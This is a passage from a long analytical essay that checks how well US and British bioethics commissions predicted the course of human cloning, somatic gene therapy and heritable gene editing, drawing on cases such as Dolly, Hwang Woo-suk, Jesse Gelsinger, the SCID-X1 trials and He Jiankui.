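The rates are lower when counted from reconstructed eggs, at one birth from 277 for Dolly and one from 113 for the rhesus monkey. The monkey team had found that cloned monkey embryos often form a defective placenta, so they moved the inner cells of a cloned embryo into the outer layer of an embryo made by fertilisation. Cloning humans this way would use up a second embryo for every clone.

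A low birth rate alone is not evidence of injury. The first IVF figures, two births from 32 transfers, are statistically indistinguishable from Dolly's one in 29. Harm to the pregnant animals and the newborns is better evidence against cloning. The National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) collected the results of animal experiments up to August 2001. In one cattle study it describes, four of 13 pregnant cows died of complications, along with their fetuses. With so few cows, the true rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 61%, but even the lowest figure would be intolerable in women. *Animal Cloning*, a risk assessment, describes newborn cloned mice that died of breathing problems similar to those of cloned calves.

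Clones that survive infancy have done better than the Council feared. It pointed to signs of premature ageing, including Dolly's early arthritis. Dolly's keepers put her down in 2003, aged six, because she had a lung tumour, but a common sheep virus causes that disease. In 2016 researchers at the University of Nottingham reported on 13 cloned sheep aged seven to nine, four of them from the same cell line as Dolly. Their blood pressure and metabolism were normal, and few had more than mild arthritis. The study covered only survivors, so it doesn't show how many clones died before or soon after birth.

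The Commission was right that cloning was unsafe in 1997. The Council was also right that cloning would not become as safe as ordinary reproduction "for decades if at all", if "decades" means at least twenty years. It also said that evidence of normal, healthy lives in cloned primates was decades away. This will probably prove right too, because the first monkeys to survive cloning from body cells were born in late 2017 and macaques can live for more than 25 years. The question of what cloning would do to a human child remains undecided. It doesn't fit well under the label for tests that the advice itself prevented, because Congress did not enact the advice and almost every capable scientist already agreed with it.

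### Claims that someone had cloned a baby

In June 2001, shortly before he became chair of the Council, Kass told a House subcommittee that public demand for cloning was "extremely low" (Kass 2001, *The Ethics of Cloning*). He also warned that, if newspapers were right, reputable scientists and physicians planned to produce the first human clone within a year. Panos Zavos, a fertility specialist in Kentucky who had such plans, said that thousands of people had emailed to ask for a clone.

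The predicted births did not happen. In July 2002 the Council noted that one physician claimed to have started several clonal pregnancies, but it knew of no credible evidence that anyone had attempted one. That December, Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. It promised independent DNA tests but never provided them. In 2009 Zavos claimed to have transferred 11 cloned embryos to four women, without producing a baby.

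A true claim of human cloning would be easy to prove, because the child's nuclear DNA would match the donor's almost perfectly. By late 2026 nobody had produced such a match. The doctors and newspapers that predicted an imminent clone were therefore wrong. The Council said only that people must consider the eventual cloning of humans "a serious possibility".

Kass's forecast of low demand is harder to judge, because nobody has offered a cloning procedure that works. The emails sent to Zavos are weak evidence of demand, since sending one required no commitment. Most of the medical reasons for cloning that the Council listed had another solution by then or soon afterwards, mainly single-sperm injection (ICSI) and embryo screening. Screening can also identify an embryo whose tissue would match a sick sibling's. These alternatives suggest that demand would be weak, but they don't settle whether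 the forecast was right.

### The divided vote on research

Cloning for research is mainly a way to obtain stem cells that match the patient who supplied the nucleus. In theory, the patient's immune system would not reject tissue made from these cells. Researchers could also grow cells with a patient's inherited disease and watch the disease develop in the laboratory. In 2002 these uses were still mostly hypothetical. The company Advanced Cell Technology had made 19 cloned human embryos, but 16 never divided and the other three stopped dividing by the six-cell stage.

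The President's Council on Bioethics split over whether to allow this work. When members considered it on its own merits, seven would have permitted it with regulation, three wanted a moratorium and seven wanted a ban. In the final vote, ten supported a four-year moratorium and seven supported regulated research. PBS NewsHour's *President's Council Rejects Complete Cloning Ban* (2002) reports that one member took no position. Only three members had preferred a moratorium, so the majority evidently depended on members who would have preferred a permanent ban.

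The ten gave several reasons for waiting:

- Making embryos solely for experiments crosses a moral boundary that much of the public does not want to cross.
- Nobody had shown, even in animals, that cloned embryos offered something scientists could not get elsewhere.
- Four years would allow time for animal research and for a search for less divisive alternatives.
- Without cloned embryos in laboratories, nobody could transfer one to a womb.
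- Scientists who wanted the moratorium to end would have a reason to help design proper regulation.

Those who wanted a permanent ban had accepted a moratorium that would lapse after four years unless Congress acted. The majority doubted that many scientists would emigrate. Michigan and Germany had banned all human cloning and still had thriving biotechnology industries.

The seven replied that millions of patients might benefit and that only the research could show how much. They wanted laboratories to directly compare adult, embryonic and cloned stem cells. They argued that animal experiments could not replace these comparisons, because the aim was to understand human disease. Under their proposal, a regulator would license every project, track each cloned embryo, ban its sale and enforce the 14-day limit. In a personal statement published by the President's Council on Bioethics, one member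 called it "logically flawed" to suspend the research while waiting for better information.

### The Hwang fraud and its egg donors

For almost two years, fabricated results made it seem that supporters of research cloning had won the scientific argument. In February 2004, Hwang Woo-suk of Seoul National University announced in *Science* that his team had grown stem cells from a cloned human embryo. In May 2005, the team claimed in a second *Science* paper to have made eleven more stem cell lines, matched to individual patients. A university investigation found in January 2006 that the team had fabricated the results and had no cloned human stem cells. Anyone who checked the Council's doubts in the summer of 2005 would have marked them wrong because of these two papers.

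Hwang's team had used more than 2,000 eggs from about 120 women for research that produced nothing. Many of the women were paid, and two were junior researchers in Hwang's laboratory, who may have found it hard to refuse. Some needed treatment for overstimulated ovaries. Both groups on the Council had foreseen this kind of harm. The majority wanted rules against improper inducements and the exploitation of vulnerable women, and the minority wanted rules on payment. Within four years, the harm they had warned about occurred in South Korea.

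In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon did what Hwang had claimed to do, growing the first genuine stem-cell lines from cloned human embryos. The team used the nuclei of cells from a fetus and a baby. One improvement was adding caffeine, which kept the eggs from starting to develop too soon. Other teams succeeded with adults' cells in 2014. By then most researchers had found an easier way to get matching cells.

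### Reprogrammed cells and the 2005 paper

In August 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University reported turning a mouse's skin cells into something very like embryonic stem cells. They used viruses to put 24 genes that seemed important in embryonic stem cells into the skin cells, then left the genes out one at a time until they found four that were enough. In November 2007 Yamanaka's group and James Thomson's in Wisconsin each did the same with human cells. The method needs neither eggs nor embryos, and the cells match the patient. Ian Wilmut, who had cloned Dolly, gave up plans to clone human embryos and turned to reprogramming.

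The Council had discussed this possibility in a white paper of May 2005, *Alternative Sources of Pluripotent Stem Cells*. It considered four ways to obtain the cells without destroying a living embryo:

| Proposal | Council's view in 2005 |
|---|---|
| Take cells from embryos that have already died | Acceptable for basic research, under strict guidelines |
| Remove a cell from a living embryo that will become a child | Unacceptable in humans |
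| Engineer an embryo-like object that cannot develop | Not yet acceptable with human material |
| Reprogram ordinary body cells | Ethically unproblematic, if it became practical |

The paper described the fourth route quite accurately. In one version, scientists would identify the substances that reset a cell's nucleus, which might be present in embryonic stem cells as well as eggs, and apply them to ordinary cells. The Council thought this version was unlikely to "yield results in the near future". Takahashi and Yamanaka reported reprogramming cells fifteen months later. They worked from genes active in stem cells rather than from substances isolated from eggs, but the principle was similar enough that the Council's forecast about timing should count as not borne out. The Council also predicted that scientists would widely embrace reprogramming if it worked, and they did.

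The Council deserves some credit for promoting the idea, though not for originating it. In 1997 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission had already written about returning body cells to an earlier state so that doctors would not need embryos, and called the strategy "highly speculative". Progress Educational Trust's *US bioethics council suggests embryo stem cell alternatives* reports that two of the three research scientists among the Council's 18 members "vigorously rejected" the 2005 paper's recommendations.

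Reprogramming also helps settle the 2002 argument. The majority had said that an acceptable alternative might appear before the moratorium ended. A moratorium enacted in July 2002 would have expired in July 2006, a month before the mouse results and sixteen months before the human ones. The claim that a pause could produce no useful information was mistaken, since the decisive experiment used mice. Patients would probably have lost little, because nobody obtained cloned human stem cells during those four years, and no approved treatment uses them today.

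The minority was right about other things. Yamanaka's list of genes came from earlier work on embryonic stem cells, so a society that had banned all research on embryos, including those of mice, might have waited much longer for reprogramming. Scientists also still wanted the comparison the minority had asked for. When they made it in 2014, one team found that cloned cells resembled ordinary embryonic stem cells more closely than reprogrammed cells did, while another found similar numbers of defects in both. Cloning could also help patients with mitochondrial disease, because it replaces nearly all of a cell's mitochondria, the small structures that supply its energy, while reprogramming leaves the faulty ones in place.

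Some members of the Council had opposed research cloning because they expected it to make cloned children much more likely. Britain has allowed the research under licence since 2001 but made it a crime to put a cloned embryo into a woman, and nobody is known to have broken that law. Laboratories have been able to grow cloned human embryos to the necessary stage since 2013. There is no sign so far that research cloning has led to reproductive cloning.

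### Why has nobody cloned a child?

The law can't be the whole explanation. Many countries ban cloning to produce children, and at least six had done so by June 1997, but the United States has no federal statute against it and many states have none either. The Food and Drug Administration says that any attempt needs its permission. A determined doctor with rich clients could still have looked for a country with weaker rules, as Zavos claimed to have done.

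The technical difficulty is easier to measure. To get two healthy macaques from fetal cells, the Shanghai team transferred 79 embryos to 21 females. At that rate, a human birth would take about 40 embryos and ten surrogate mothers, most of whom would never become pregnant or would miscarry. But people who want to clone themselves or a dead relative usually need cells from someone already born. When the team used adult cells, it transferred embryos to 42 females, and neither of the two infants born survived. A client would have to recruit dozens of women, and the attempt would probably still fail.

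Demand for human cloning might be stronger if cloning succeeded more often. Some dog owners pay companies about $50,000 to clone a pet. They accept a process with many failed pregnancies, which other dogs go through out of their sight. Few of these owners would want to have a child that way, and few women would agree to be surrogates.

Moral disapproval probably matters too, because it deters the people most likely to succeed. The teams that cloned human embryos in 2013 and 2014 had the skill to attempt a pregnancy, and they had careers and licences to lose. But the animal results were reason enough not to try, so their restraint doesn't show whether disapproval alone would have stopped them. Heritable gene editing is better evidence. It met similar disapproval but required only ordinary IVF and a cheap editing tool, and a scientist went ahead. The poor odds of success are therefore probably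 a bigger reason than disapproval that there are no cloned children.

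## Checking the verdicts on gene therapy for patients

Doctors attempted gene therapy before any commission had judged it. Around 1970, researchers in Germany infected several sisters with an animal virus. The girls had a rare disorder in which the amino acid arginine builds up in the blood and can cause severe intellectual disability. People exposed to the virus had unusually low arginine, so the researchers hoped it would carry a gene for the enzyme the girls lacked into their cells. The treatment did not stop the build-up. In July 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy for beta-thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia. He removed bone marrow cells, mixed them with DNA containing a haemoglobin gene and put them back. UCLA's review board had refused permission because it wanted more animal experiments first.

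The President's Commission's *Splicing Life* (November 1982) describes both attempts and reports that Cline's apparently neither helped nor harmed his patients. NIH took away some of Cline's grants. The report originated in a letter that the heads of three national Protestant, Jewish and Catholic bodies sent to President Carter on 20 June 1980, before Cline treated anyone. The Supreme Court had just allowed a patent on a genetically altered bacterium, and the religious leaders warned of "a new era of fundamental danger" that no government agency was properly overseeing. Carter's science adviser then asked the Commission to study the question.

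### The argument of *Splicing Life*

The President's Commission concluded that changing a patient's somatic cells is much like other medicine. A bone marrow transplant already gives a patient cells with a donor's DNA. Correcting a gene in the patient's own marrow would serve the same purpose and, like a transplant, affect only the patient. The Commission acknowledged that the change would probably be permanent, whereas a doctor can stop prescribing a drug. It still thought the ordinary rules for research on human subjects would be enough, if reviewers could get expert advice on the special risks. It was much more cautious about heritable changes.

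The Commission found several different complaints in the charge that scientists were "playing God":

- Some people were expressing awe at the new knowledge, which is not an objection.
- Others meant that gene splicing interferes with nature. But so do spectacles and heart surgery, and anyone who thinks this kind of interference breaks God's law has to say why. The scholars chosen by the three religious bodies did not claim that it did. They thought people had a duty to use their abilities for human benefit.
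- Others objected to crossing the line between species, as farmers already do when they breed mules.

The remaining warning was that people may not know enough to foresee the results of their actions. The Commission took this seriously, but the warning concerns consequences, so more knowledge can in principle address it.

This was why the Commission wanted continuing oversight. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) had concentrated on laboratory accidents. The Commission wanted a successor that would also consider the intended uses of gene splicing, would not be dominated by scientists, and would be independent of NIH, which paid for much of the research. One option was a Genetic Engineering Commission of 11 to 15 people from outside government.

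NIH followed only part of this advice. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014), NIH responded in 1984 by creating what became RAC's Human Gene Therapy Subcommittee. RAC itself stayed inside NIH. The subcommittee's chair was LeRoy Walters, who had surveyed the early arguments about IVF for the Ethics Advisory Board.

### The questions each trial had to answer

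Walters's group published its questions for investigators, the "Points to Consider", in January 1985. They covered only somatic treatment, as The New York Times (1985) reported that week. The Institute of Medicine counts more than 100 questions on science and ethics, all written before anyone had submitted a human trial. An edition in force after 2000, *Points to Consider in the Design and Submission of Protocols*, shows how detailed they became. Among other things, it asked:

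- Why is this disease a good candidate, and what other treatments exist?
- What percentage of the target cells take up the new gene, and does it alter the activity of other genes?
- What laboratory evidence is there about cancer, harmful mutations and immune reactions?
- Has anyone tried a similar procedure in monkeys or other animals?
- Could the new DNA reach egg or sperm cells, or spread to other people?
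- How long will the doctors follow the patients, and what will they examine if one dies?

NIH revised the questions as it gained experience, so this edition does not show exactly what earlier applicants had to answer. Walters later reduced the original list to seven issues: the disease, the alternatives, the possible harms, the possible benefits, fair selection of patients, consent and privacy. A draft discussed in October 1984 also included a question about cost compared with other treatments, according to the Pink Sheet's *NIH rDNA Human Gene Therapy "Points to Consider" Draft Document*.

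RAC's first approval, in 1988, was for a study that only marked cells with a gene so that researchers could trace them. NIH dates its first approval of a gene therapy experiment to 1990 (Federal Register, 1996), but the Institute of Medicine gives 1989. On 14 September 1990, NIH doctors treated Ashanthi DeSilva, a four-year-old who lacked an enzyme that immune cells need. They added a working gene to some of her white blood cells. Her health improved, but she was also taking a drug that supplied the enzyme, so nobody could tell how much the gene had helped.

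### The finding that researchers had oversold their results

In 1995 Harold Varmus, the director of NIH, asked a panel to assess gene therapy. It was co-chaired by Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky, a geneticist who had served on the President's Commission. By that June, RAC had approved 106 trials and researchers had transferred genes into 597 people. In *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment*, Orkin and Motulsky (1995) concluded that none of the trials had definitively shown a benefit. Nobody had even permanently corrected a genetic disease in an animal by treating its somatic cells.

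The panel blamed "overselling" by investigators and their sponsors in universities, government and industry. It thought the field had long-term promise and pointed out that bone marrow transplants had taken more than twenty years to develop. But too few cells were taking up the new genes, many trials lacked proper controls, and only a minority seemed designed to produce useful basic knowledge. It asked for better vectors (the viruses or other carriers that deliver genes), more research on how diseases work, and more restraint in public. Industry researchers objected to the report's tone, as Brown describes in *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*.

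The President's Commission had not oversold gene therapy. It had listed four required steps, of which it said only the first was straightforward: copying the normal gene, getting it into the right cells, making it produce the right amount of protein, and avoiding harm to the cells. RAC bears more responsibility for the overselling, since it reviewed each of the 106 trials. It could ask how many cells took up a gene, but a trial could be safe enough to approve even if it was unlikely to yield much knowledge.

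According to Strickland, Varmus told gene therapists three and a half years later that the field had responded with more basic research and more caution about announcing results. A volunteer in a gene therapy trial died a few months after the speech.

### Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Diet and drugs kept it under control. He volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania, knowing it would not cure him. The researchers had first considered treating dying newborns, but the university's bioethicist, Arthur Caplan, advised them that desperate parents could not give free consent. On 13 September 1999 doctors infused a disabled adenovirus carrying the missing gene into the artery that supplies the liver. The virus set off a severe immune reaction, Gelsinger's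 organs failed, and he died four days later.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found serious breaches of the trial's rules. Gelsinger's ammonia level was above the limit for taking part. Earlier volunteers had suffered liver damage that the team should have reported promptly and that should have stopped the trial. The consent form RAC reviewed mentioned that monkeys had died after receiving a similar virus at high doses, but the form Gelsinger signed did not. James Wilson, who ran the institute responsible for the trial, had founded a company with rights to the institute's discoveries. He and the university both held shares in the company. Wilson denied that money had influenced the trial. In 2005 the university paid just over $500,000 to settle a government case without admitting wrongdoing.

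RAC had discussed the trial in December 1995. Some members were uneasy about giving the virus to people whose disease was stable, and the researchers agreed to infuse it into a vein instead of directly into the liver's blood supply. The journalist Sheryl Gay Stolberg reported that FDA later reversed this change and that nobody told RAC. By then NIH had ended RAC's power to approve or reject individual trials. According to the Institute of Medicine, NIH had first proposed abolishing the committee and transferring its work to FDA, but kept it as an advisory body after public resistance.

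The failure to report problems went well beyond Pennsylvania. NIH required researchers to report serious adverse events in gene therapy trials immediately. After Gelsinger's death, it counted 691 such events in trials that used adenoviruses, and researchers had reported only 39 of them, or 6%, as required. Many of the patients had advanced cancer, so the treatment may not have caused most of these events, but without the missing reports RAC could not look for a pattern.

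### Leukaemia in the SCID-X1 trials

The first clear cures came from a trial in Paris, where Alain Fischer and Marina Cavazzana-Calvo began treating boys in 1999 for SCID-X1, an inherited disease that leaves infants with almost no defence against infection. They used a virus to add a working gene to the boys' bone marrow cells, and most of the boys developed a working immune system. In 2002 the team announced that one boy had leukaemia. Of the 20 boys treated in the Paris trial and a similar one in London, five developed leukaemia, and one of them died.

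The President's Commission had warned of almost exactly this danger twenty years earlier. It wrote that new DNA might land inside another gene and create a worse defect than the one doctors were trying to correct. In most of the leukaemia cases, the virus had inserted itself near a gene that promotes cell growth, and a genetic switch in the virus turned that gene on. The Commission had imagined a broken gene rather than an overactive one, but it had identified the main source of risk, that doctors could not control where the DNA went.

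The size of the risk would have been hard to learn beforehand because the leukaemias took more than two years to appear, and the Paris team had treated most of its patients before the first boy became ill. Ten patients would probably have been enough to reveal the risk if they had been followed for long enough. If the true risk was one in four, the chance of seeing no cases among them was only 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Pausing for three years after each small group would have exposed fewer boys, but some of those waiting would probably have died of infection or of complications from a poorly matched transplant.

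Researchers later removed the switch from the virus, and a second generation of SCID-X1 trials went much better. The danger returned in other treatments, including Skysona, which the FDA approved in 2022 for boys with a fatal inherited brain disease. By mid-2025, ten of the 67 boys in its trials had developed blood cancer, and the FDA restricted it to boys without a suitable matched donor for a transplant.

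### Cures that cost millions

The FDA approved its first gene therapy, a treatment that alters a leukaemia patient's own immune cells, in 2017. China had approved one in 2003 and the European Union in 2012. The table gives some later American approvals with their list prices at launch.

| Treatment | Disease | Approved | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxturna | Inherited blindness | 2017 | $850,000 for both eyes |
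| Zolgensma | Spinal muscular atrophy | 2019 | $2.1 million |
| Hemgenix | Haemophilia B | 2022 | $3.5 million |
| Elevidys | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | 2023 | $3.2 million |
| Casgevy | Sickle-cell disease | 2023 | $2.2 million |
| Lenmeldy | Metachromatic leukodystrophy, a fatal brain disease | 2024 | $4.25 million |

Some of these treatments work very well. Most infants with severe spinal muscular atrophy used to die or need permanent help with breathing before age two. Many of those treated early with Zolgensma can now sit, and some can walk. Most patients who receive gene therapy for beta-thalassaemia, the disease Cline tried to treat in 1980, no longer need blood transfusions.

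The President's Commission asked whether the benefits and costs of gene splicing would be shared fairly, but did not forecast prices. Casgevy's makers estimated that about 16,000 Americans had sickle-cell disease severe enough to qualify for the treatment. Treating them all at the list price would cost about $35 billion, a large sum even for a rich country. Companies argue that one dose can replace decades of expensive care, which is plausible for haemophilia if the effect lasts. Glybera, the first European treatment, was unprofitable despite a price of about $1 million, and its maker withdrew it in 2017 after a single commercial sale.

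In February 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a drug made for him alone. His disease blocks the same chemical pathway as Gelsinger's, and some of his doctors worked at the university that ran Gelsinger's trial. In about six months the team designed an editing tool for his mutation and packed it in fat particles that travel to the liver, where it changes a single letter of DNA. After three doses he could eat more protein and needed less medicine. He is only one patient, there was no comparison group, and the doctors did not take a liver sample to count the corrected cells. The treatment resembles what the Commission called "gene surgery", which deals with the faulty gene itself. The Commission had expected this to come well after the simpler method of adding a normal copy.

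Patients have continued to die after gene therapy. In 2024 FDA extended its approval of Elevidys to patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy who could no longer walk, although the main trial had missed its goal and FDA reviewers objected. Two teenagers in this group died of liver failure after treatment in 2025. FDA withdrew that part of the approval in November and added its most serious warning. In January 2026 FDA halted two trials by the company Regenxbio because a child treated several years earlier had developed a brain tumour. Early tests suggested that the viral vector's DNA had activated a growth gene, although doctors had thought that type of virus was unlikely to cause cancer.

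### How the forecasts scored

| Claim in *Splicing Life* | Later evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At first, engineered drugs and genetic screening will matter more than gene therapy | Engineered insulin reached patients in 1982, the first FDA-approved gene therapy in 2017 | Borne out |
| Gene therapy may cure some single-gene diseases | Lasting benefit in several immune and blood diseases | Borne out |
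| Inserted DNA could do worse harm than the original defect | Leukaemia after SCID-X1 treatment | Borne out |
| Somatic treatment is very unlikely to change egg or sperm cells by accident (most experts, as the Commission reported) | No known case of a child inheriting such a change | Borne out so far |
| Predictable genetic changes to traits such as aggression are highly unlikely in the foreseeable future | Nobody has made one | Borne out |

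This record is better than the Ethics Advisory Board's on IVF, though the Commission said only that cures and harm could happen. Its warning about inserted DNA deserves more credit than most because it described a specific mechanism. The Commission was worse at judging the pace of progress. It gave no date for gene therapy, but it remarked that forecasts had "frequently underestimated the pace of new knowledge". Over the next 35 years, people who forecast cures mostly expected them too soon.

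Its verdict that somatic therapy is acceptable has lasted. In Britain, the Clothier Committee reached much the same conclusion in 1992. It found no fundamentally new ethical problem in treating somatic cells, but wanted doctors to begin with serious diseases that had no good treatment and to regard every case as research. The government took its advice and set up the Gene Therapy Advisory Committee to review each proposal.

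### Was the trouble foresight or enforcement?

Gelsinger's death resulted mainly from a failure to enforce the rules. Reviewers had worried about the risk to stable patients, the team knew about the monkey deaths, and the trial had a stopping rule. More questions on the form would have helped little, because the researchers did not report what they had already seen.

The President's Commission did foresee the conflict of interest, but the government only partly acted on its warning. In 1982 the Commission observed that academic biologists were forming ties with industry, and argued that the public should trust experts only when they had no serious conflicts of interest. It also wanted to separate oversight from funding, but RAC remained part of NIH, which funded much of the research. Independence from NIH might not have saved Gelsinger, however, since FDA was already separate and the two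 agencies shared information badly.

Doctors in the SCID-X1 trials knew that inserted DNA might cause cancer, followed their patients closely and announced the first case quickly. The main problem was that they had underestimated how often it would happen, rather than a lack of foresight or enforcement. Britain's committee had reviewed the London trial, but one of the ten boys treated still developed leukaemia, so stronger national review did not protect patients from a risk that nobody had measured. With Elevidys, the regulator approved wider use despite warnings from its own reviewers.

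After 1999 the government mainly tried to improve reporting. NIH and FDA agreed to coordinate their reports of adverse events and built a public database, and RAC began reviewing new trials before local boards did, so that the boards could use its advice. In 2019 NIH stopped requiring researchers to send it their trial plans and adverse-event reports, and RAC's public reviews ended. FDA and local boards still review trials, but in 2014 the Institute of Medicine noted that RAC was the only one of these bodies that did so in public.

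### Did the commissions stop asking what gene therapy was for?

The sociologist John Evans thinks the Commission and RAC made the debate too narrow. In *Playing God?* (2002), he traced who cited whom in writing on human genetic engineering from the late 1950s to the mid-1990s. In the early years, theologians and scientists argued about ends, such as what sort of beings people should try to become. Later, bioethicists dominated the debate and mostly asked whether a technique was a safe and fair means to ends that everyone already accepted, such as health and free choice. Evans thinks government commissions encouraged this change because officials have to justify decisions to citizens with different beliefs, and so prefer principles that seem neutral. Scientists also preferred advisory bodies to the wider public, which might ask whether to proceed at all rather than how.

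*Splicing Life* contains good evidence for this view. It turns the religious objection to "playing God" into a question about consequences, which experts can study. RAC asked why a disease was a good candidate for gene therapy, but not whether people should be altering human genes at all.

One reply to Evans is that the religious scholars did much of the narrowing themselves. They told the President's Commission that gene splicing was not absolutely forbidden but raised questions about responsible use. The Commission's report also discusses ends at length, including whether genetic engineering would change what parents owe their children or what it means to be human. Few people dispute the goal of curing a child's fatal disease, so a review of somatic trials could reasonably concentrate on means. Evans's criticism is stronger for heritable change and enhancement, where people do disagree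 about the purpose.

Price is the exception because it raises a question about ends, namely whether a health service should spend $2 million on one child or on many others. That question arises even when the treatment is safe and the parents have consented. The 1984 draft called for investigators to compare costs, but a committee that reviews one trial at a time has no budget to divide or authority to set a price.

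## Checking the line against heritable genetic change

For about 35 years, the bodies that approved gene therapy for patients refused to consider similar changes in eggs, sperm or embryos. *Splicing Life* had urged much greater caution about changes that descendants would inherit, and the NIH committee that reviewed American trials would not consider proposals for them. Britain's Clothier Committee advised in 1992 that nobody should attempt germline change yet. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty on biomedicine, forbids any intervention that aims to alter the genes of a person's descendants. *Gene-edited babies*, an essay from the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable modification, describes policymakers in dozens of countries agreeing to support gene therapy for sick people and to put heritable change off limits.

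Supporters of this line gave four main reasons:

- A mistake made in an embryo can reach every cell of the child's body and pass to later generations.
- Descendants cannot consent to the change.
- Few families need it, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen their embryos.
- Parents might go on to choose traits that have nothing to do with disease, and the rich might do so first.

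The first and third reasons depend on facts that can change. The second is weaker than it looks, because no child consents to anything parents and doctors do before birth, including ordinary IVF. Only the fourth would still apply to a perfectly safe technique. A commission that relies mainly on safety should therefore expect governments to reconsider the question when the technique improves.

One group of doctors had crossed the line before most people noticed. In March 2001, researchers at Saint Barnabas in New Jersey announced that they had helped about twenty women become pregnant by injecting material from donors' eggs into the women's eggs. The material contained mitochondria, which carry a little DNA, and the researchers called the result the first successful "germ-line modification". Parens and Knowles (2003) report in *Reprogenetics and Public Policy* that the technique was advertised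 on the internet before the FDA intervened. The NIH committee refused to consider germline proposals, but this did not affect the fertility clinic, which was private and never submitted one.

### From "no" to "only if"

The question became urgent with CRISPR, a cheap editing tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. As the cell repairs the cut, researchers try to make it copy in the sequence they want. Chinese teams reported editing monkeys in 2014, and in 2015 they reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into children. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be "irresponsible" to edit embryos for pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" on the proposed use. Congress also barred the FDA that month from spending money to review proposals for trials with edited embryos.

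Fourteen months later, the US National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017) replaced the flat "no" with conditions. It concluded that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted", but only after much more research, for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. *Committee Says Human Genome Editing Ethically Permissible*, a Relias Media report for medical readers, called this the clearest break from earlier norms.

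The committee also dropped the summit's requirement for a consensus. Its ten conditions instead include continuing public participation, which a country can have without reaching one. The committee expected both supporters and opponents of germline editing to accept the list, since supporters could see it as a responsible way forward and opponents might conclude that it was strict enough to prevent every trial. It also predicted that germline editing would be too rare in the foreseeable future to greatly affect how common inherited diseases are. The prediction has held so far, with three known births of edited children since then.

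The Nuffield Council on Bioethics went further in July 2018. It thought heritable editing could be acceptable, and not only for disease, if it was consistent with the welfare of the future person and did not increase disadvantage, discrimination or division in society. It wanted a public debate before any change in British law and, if the law did change, a licence for each case.

The Council also rejected the common description of embryo editing as a way to prevent disease. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) quotes the Council's remark that an embryo not yet transferred "is not an actual person but a possible person". Because the parents could choose not to have a genetically related child, the Council compared editing to infertility treatment. When it published this advice, a woman in China was already pregnant with edited twins.

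### He Jiankui and the ten conditions

On 25 November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV and their mother did not. He Jiankui's team injected the editing tool into the eggs just after injecting the sperm, to disable *CCR5*, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. People who inherit two copies of a disabled version of the gene, which lacks 32 letters of DNA, are highly resistant to the virus. A third edited child was born later to another couple.

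He told a summit in Hong Kong that he had met the 2017 conditions. The table checks that claim.

| Condition in the 2017 report | He's experiment | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No reasonable alternative | Doctors could already prevent a father from passing HIV to a child | No |
| Only to prevent a serious disease or condition | HIV infection is serious, but the embryos had neither the virus nor an inherited disease | Arguable |
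| Only genes shown to cause the disease or strongly predispose to it | Nearly everyone has the normal *CCR5* gene, and it does not cause disease | No |
| Only changes to versions that are common and associated with ordinary health | The edits made new versions of the gene instead of the known 32-letter deletion | No |
| Credible data on risks and benefits | Thin reports of work on mice, monkeys and embryos | No |
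| Rigorous oversight during the trial | The university said it knew nothing of the work | No |
| Plans for follow-up over several generations | A promise to monitor the girls until they were 18 | In part |
| Maximum transparency | Secret until after the birth | No |
| Continuing reassessment, with public participation | None | No |
| Reliable means of preventing other uses | None | No |

He therefore broke at least eight of the ten conditions. The first failure was enough to rule out the experiment. As *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* recounts, HIV specialists pointed out at once that existing methods prevent transmission from father to child without gene editing. On the third condition, almost everyone would qualify for treatment if a normal *CCR5* gene counted as a predisposition to HIV infection, as a defender could argue.

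The edits also failed to give the twins proven protection against HIV. *Gene-edited babies: What went wrong and what could go wrong* examines the team's DNA results. According to those results, one twin had a normal copy of the gene and a copy missing 15 DNA letters, so she can probably still catch HIV. The second twin had two altered copies, but nobody had tested whether they would block the virus or have other effects.

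The ten conditions do not cover some of the experiment's worst failings. They do not mention consent, presumably because the ordinary rules for human research already require it. The law professor Greely (2019), in *CRISPRd Babies*, counts "highly questionable consent" and apparent fraud among the experiment's faults. According to *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*, the couples were offered IVF, care and allowances worth about $40,000, and nobody explained the technical terms or suggested other ways of avoiding HIV. The owners of the hospital that had supposedly approved the work said signatures on the ethics application appeared to be forged, BioPharma Dive reported.

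### Did the 2017 report open the door?

He had used the report from the start. In an ethics document dated March 2017, a month after the report was published, he told hospital reviewers that the American academies had approved the editing of embryos to treat serious disease "for the first time". The academies are not a regulator and had approved nothing, and their report said that heritable editing was not ready to be tried in people. MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?* still holds the committee partly responsible, because it declined to back a moratorium and its main message, despite its caution, was that edited children were permissible in principle. Scott and Selin, in *What to Expect when Expecting CRISPR Baby Number Four*, also write that the report "opened the door" in narrow cases and did not guard against what followed.

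In the National Academy of Medicine's *U.S. NAS and NAM Presidents Issue Statement on the Second International Summit*, the presidents of the two academies defended the report by saying that He had not followed guidelines like those of 2017, and that ignoring them was irresponsible. The table supports their defence. But the critics' complaint was that the report could give an excuse to someone who broke its conditions, however clear those conditions were.

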